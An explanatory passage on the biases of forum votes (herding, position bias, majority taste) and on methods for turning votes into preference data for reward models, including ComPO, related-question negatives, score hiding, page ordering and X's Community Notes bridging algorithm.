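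The formula treats the two scores as votes in a contest between the comments, although no voter had to choose between them. Like the score ratio, it barely reflects how many people voted. Scores of 4 and 2 give the same target, 0.62, as scores of 1,000 and 600.

VPO therefore reduces the effect of luck when two scores are close, but does not correct for herding or page position. If one comment reaches 400 points because of an early lead while an equally good one stops at 90, the target is still 0.82. A developer could correct the votes for herding and page position before calculating the targets, but Cho and colleagues did not test this.

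### Losing answers from other questions

Preference pairs from one thread teach a reward model little about relevance, because nearly every answer in the thread addresses the question. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) added pairs in which the losing answer came from a similar question on Stack Exchange. They sampled the losing answers in proportion to their upvotes. A losing answer could therefore be as long, polished and popular as the winner, so the model had to learn to score answers by whether they addressed the question.

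The researchers tested small models, with about 220 million parameters, on questions that each had a few real answers mixed in among about 40 answers to related questions. The score was the average of 1 divided by the rank the model gave the top-voted answer, multiplied by 100. A model that always ranked that answer first would score 100, and one that always ranked it second would score 50. Training on upvotes alone gave a score of 31.2, and adding answers to related questions as losing answers raised it to 64.3. On r/explainlikeimfive, which was not in the training data, the score rose from 11.1 to 54.5.

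The test used the same kind of wrong answers as the training data, so a large gain is unsurprising. The gain did not carry over to a comparison with human judgments, in which at least three people judged each pair of chatbot answers to difficult research questions. The model trained on upvotes alone agreed with the majority in only 38.3% of pairs, worse than guessing, and adding answers to related questions as losing examples lowered the figure to 34.2%. People preferred GPT-4's answer to ChatGPT's in 94% of cases, but the upvote model agreed with them in only 28%.

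Rosset and colleagues raised agreement to 66.8% by adding pairs of answers made with a language model's help. Some pairs ranked an answer based on search results above one written without them. Others ranked a sound answer above a copy with false claims inserted, or a combination of the two top-voted answers above a less popular one. People checked samples of each type, and the researchers discarded any type in which people chose the higher-ranked answer less than 70% of the time.

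This method adds information that votes can't provide, but it does not correct the votes. Most of the improvement in agreement with people came from comparisons that no forum voter had made.

### Learning each community's preferences

When a developer mixes votes from many subreddits, the model learns an average that may suit none of them. *ComPO*, by Sachin Kumar, Chan Young Park and colleagues, puts the subreddit's name before each question during training so that the model can learn different preferences for r/Conservative and r/askliberal. Its 1.37 million training pairs come from 187 subreddits. In each pair, the winner must be the later comment, as in SHP, and its score must be at least twice the loser's.

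Giving reward models the subreddit's name raised their accuracy only slightly, from 0.1 percentage points in science subreddits to 1.2 points in those about gender and sexuality. The name had a larger effect on a language model's answers. Human raters guessed which of two answers would get more upvotes in a given subreddit. On average, they chose the model given the name 46.5% of the time and the model trained with ordinary DPO 37.1% of the time, and called the rest ties. For r/Conservative, the figures were 50.6% and 27.6%.

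Some of this may not reflect a better grasp of each community. Of ComPO's answers, 14.2% were marked as gibberish by at least one rater, compared with 18.8% of the other model's. Only 58% of the raters used the relevant subreddit at least occasionally. In a more specific test, the researchers gave the model the name of a random subreddit on a similar subject, and GPT-4 compared the resulting answer with the one written for the right subreddit. GPT-4 chose the answer written for the wrong subreddit 41% of the time in politics and 48% in finance. So the model had learned some differences between communities, but only modest ones.

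ComPO keeps one community's taste from overriding another's, but the majority within each subreddit still decides which answers count as better there. Kumar and colleagues warn that such a model could reinforce echo chambers and marginalise members who disagree with their own community. Someone using it to look for counterarguments might get the answer their own side would upvote.

### Hiding scores

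A forum can reduce herding by hiding earlier votes. Wu and Huberman, whose work Glenski and Weninger summarise, compared a site that showed earlier ratings with one that hid them until the user had rated. Where people could see the ratings, later opinions tended to reinforce earlier ones and become more extreme. But the two sites may have differed in other ways.

Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, showed paid participants a list of 100 science stories, with or without vote counts. People who saw the counts voted for 66% of the stories they opened, compared with 50% for those who did not. The counts may have changed some opinions, but people who saw them also opened fewer stories and favoured those with many votes, so some of the difference may come from opening better stories.

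The experiment also shows why forums display scores. Participants who saw them spent less effort evaluating stories, and the researchers found no loss in recommendation quality.

LessWrong users raised the same issue when discussing *lesswrong shows you social signals before the comment*, a post that suggests hiding scores for an hour or moving them below the comment. One user objected that people read perhaps a tenth of what they scroll past and need scores to decide what to read. The same user often upvotes comments that seem to have been downvoted unfairly, which requires seeing the scores. In Muchnik and colleagues' experiment, upvotes of this kind helped comments recover from a random downvote.

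Hiding vote counts also doesn't reduce position bias if votes still determine the order of comments. Readers could even guess from a comment's position that other people liked it.

### Changing the order of the page

Showing posts in random order removes the advantage of being near the top, but readers then see more dull posts. Lerman and Hogg (2014), in *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, measured both effects with a similar list of 100 stories and no visible vote counts. They defined a story's appeal as the share of people who voted for it when the order was random. They tested two of the other orders twice, with new participants each time.

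| Order of the page | Correlation between votes and appeal | Share of the first 20 places held by the most appealing fifth of stories |
|---|---|---|
| Random | This order defines appeal | About 20% |
| Most recent vote first | 0.69 and 0.70 | Below 40% for most people |
| Most votes first | 0.53 and 0.56 | At least 40% for most people |
| Same order for everyone | 0.36 | Fixed in advance |

Putting the most recently upvoted story first was a good compromise. A story rose whenever someone voted for it, then sank as others got votes, so no early leader could stay at the top for long. The results were also more repeatable. Among the most appealing quarter of stories, votes in the two runs correlated at 0.81, compared with 0.34 when the page put the stories with the most votes first. These were science stories whose appeal stayed stable for months, so the figures may not hold for news.

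A forum could also show the page in random order to only a few readers, estimate quality from their votes, and use those estimates to rank the page for everyone else. *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets* gives some support for this. In its simulated music market, ranking songs by estimated quality led to more downloads than either random order or ranking by past downloads.

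In the LessWrong discussion, one user made a similar suggestion, to show three random comments with hidden scores above each discussion. Another replied that even popular posts have only five to ten top-level comments, so little of the sorting would remain. The idea would work better on a large Reddit thread. The random comments would get few votes, but those votes would be almost free of herding and position bias. A developer could use them to make preference pairs or to check a correction such as Liu and colleagues'.

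### Voting separately on quality and agreement

LessWrong also tries to stop people from using downvotes to express disagreement. Readers can vote on whether a comment is worth reading and, separately, on whether they agree with it. Only the first vote affects the author's karma and the order in which comments appear. The Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who study how to do the most good, later adopted the same system.

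The two votes still tend to go together. *overall karma vs agreement karma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found a strong relationship between them in the first year. People may still upvote comments they already agree with, or good arguments may persuade them. One reader pointed out that comments seen by more people also collect more votes of both kinds. Comparing each comment's share of positive votes instead of its total would remove most of this effect.

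There were exceptions, including a comment that many people agreed with but downvoted heavily. Established users' votes also carry more weight, so the totals don't show how many people voted. One reader noticed that the comments with the most agreement were mostly defences against criticism, often of the movement's leaders.

None of this shows whether the second vote protects dissent. A forum could test this by removing the agreement button from randomly chosen discussions and checking whether unpopular opinions lose more karma there. If the button works, developers could also use its votes to find comments with high karma and low agreement, which are likely to be well-argued dissent. With an ordinary score, they could not tell these from mediocre comments that nobody minded.

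### Rewarding agreement between opponents

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, limits the power of a majority in a different way. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate them helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, an approach researchers call bridging.

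*Birdwatch* (2022), which takes its title from the system's original name, describes the method, a form of matrix factorisation. It predicts the rating that user u gives to note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, and i_u is how lenient this user is. The numbers f_u and f_n are the positions of the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, and their product is positive when both are on the same side. The term i_n is the note's helpfulness after the model has accounted for the other terms. X shows a note if i_n is at least 0.40.

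The model infers viewpoints without labels for who is on the left or the right, by finding those that best account for differences in how people vote (*Rescuing Counterspeech*, 2024). It also favors viewpoint as the explanation for ratings, because the penalty for large values is five times as high for i_u and i_n as for the viewpoint numbers (*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, 2026). A note therefore gets a high i_n only if shared viewpoints cannot explain its support.

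In the example below, users on one side have f_u = −1 and users on the other have f_u = +1. All users are equally lenient, μ is 0.25, and the calculation omits the penalties.

| | Helpful votes, one side | Helpful votes, other side | All helpful votes | f_n | i_n | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 190 of 200 (95%) | 2 of 40 (5%) | 192 of 240 (80%) | −0.45 | 0.25 | No |
| Note B | 30 of 40 (75%) | 28 of 40 (70%) | 58 of 80 (72.5%) | −0.025 | 0.475 | Yes |

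For note A, the formula must give 0.25 + i_n − f_n = 0.95 for one side and 0.25 + i_n + f_n = 0.05 for the other. Adding the two equations gives i_n = 0.25. Note A has more than three times as many helpful votes as note B, and a larger share of its votes are helpful, but note B scores higher because both sides like it. More votes from note A's supporters would not help, since the model already predicts them.

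*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a study with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, also uses a simpler rule that ranks each statement by its lowest approval in any group. Note A would score 5% and note B 70%. This rule is easier to explain, but someone has to define the groups first.

### What bridging costs

Bridging makes publication slower and rarer. X refits the model every hour to about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, but a new note still needs enough ratings. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that the penalty on i_n has the same effect as starting each note with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. If a note's real ratings average 0.6 after the model adjusts for leniency and viewpoint, it needs 18 of them to reach 0.40, or 36 if they average 0.5. Note B, with 80 ratings, would fall from 0.475 to 0.43 and still appear.

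This delay protects the system from chance and from small organised groups, but a misleading post can spread widely in the meantime. X's designers accepted this risk. *Birdwatch* explains that they cared more about not showing bad notes than about showing every good one, and that ratings of most notes were highly polarised. *Needs More Ratings* proposes a rule that would publish more notes sooner by comparing each candidate with notes X has already published.

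Agreement between opponents also doesn't prove that a note is accurate. Both sides can share a mistake, and one side can reject a true note because it dislikes the conclusion. A true note that 95% of one side and 5% of the other rate as helpful gets the same i_n as a false note with the same ratings.

The rules may also encourage a new form of conformity. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) points out that when the system classifies a note as not helpful, users who rated it helpful may receive negative feedback. A user who wants to avoid this has a reason to guess the consensus and rate to match it instead of giving an honest opinion.

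X's model has only one scale of viewpoints. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) says the company chose this to avoid overfitting, or mistaking chance patterns for real ones. The model can therefore require agreement across the division that best explains the ratings, but not across others. If that division is between left and right, a note could appear even if most members of a religious minority, on both the left and the right, object to it.

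### Training models on bridging votes

A developer could apply the same calculation to forum votes and label the comment with the higher i_n as preferred. A reward model trained on these labels would be less likely to favour the majority's opinions. It might also learn to prefer bland, inoffensive answers, so the developer would need to test for accuracy and usefulness as well as approval.

*ComPO* cites researchers who have tried related ideas with other data. Bakker and colleagues fine-tuned language models to find statements that people with different views could accept. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed training a model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst, which resembles ranking statements by their lowest approval.

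Applying bridging to a forum requires knowing which votes came from the same person, even if the names are hidden. X publishes its ratings and its code, so *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) could recalculate the notes' values independently. Forum data dumps do not show who voted, so a developer cannot run the same kind of calculation on them. The nearest substitute is a collection such as the public voting histories that He and colleagues studied, which may be enough for a first experiment. Only Reddit could run the calculation on everyone's votes.
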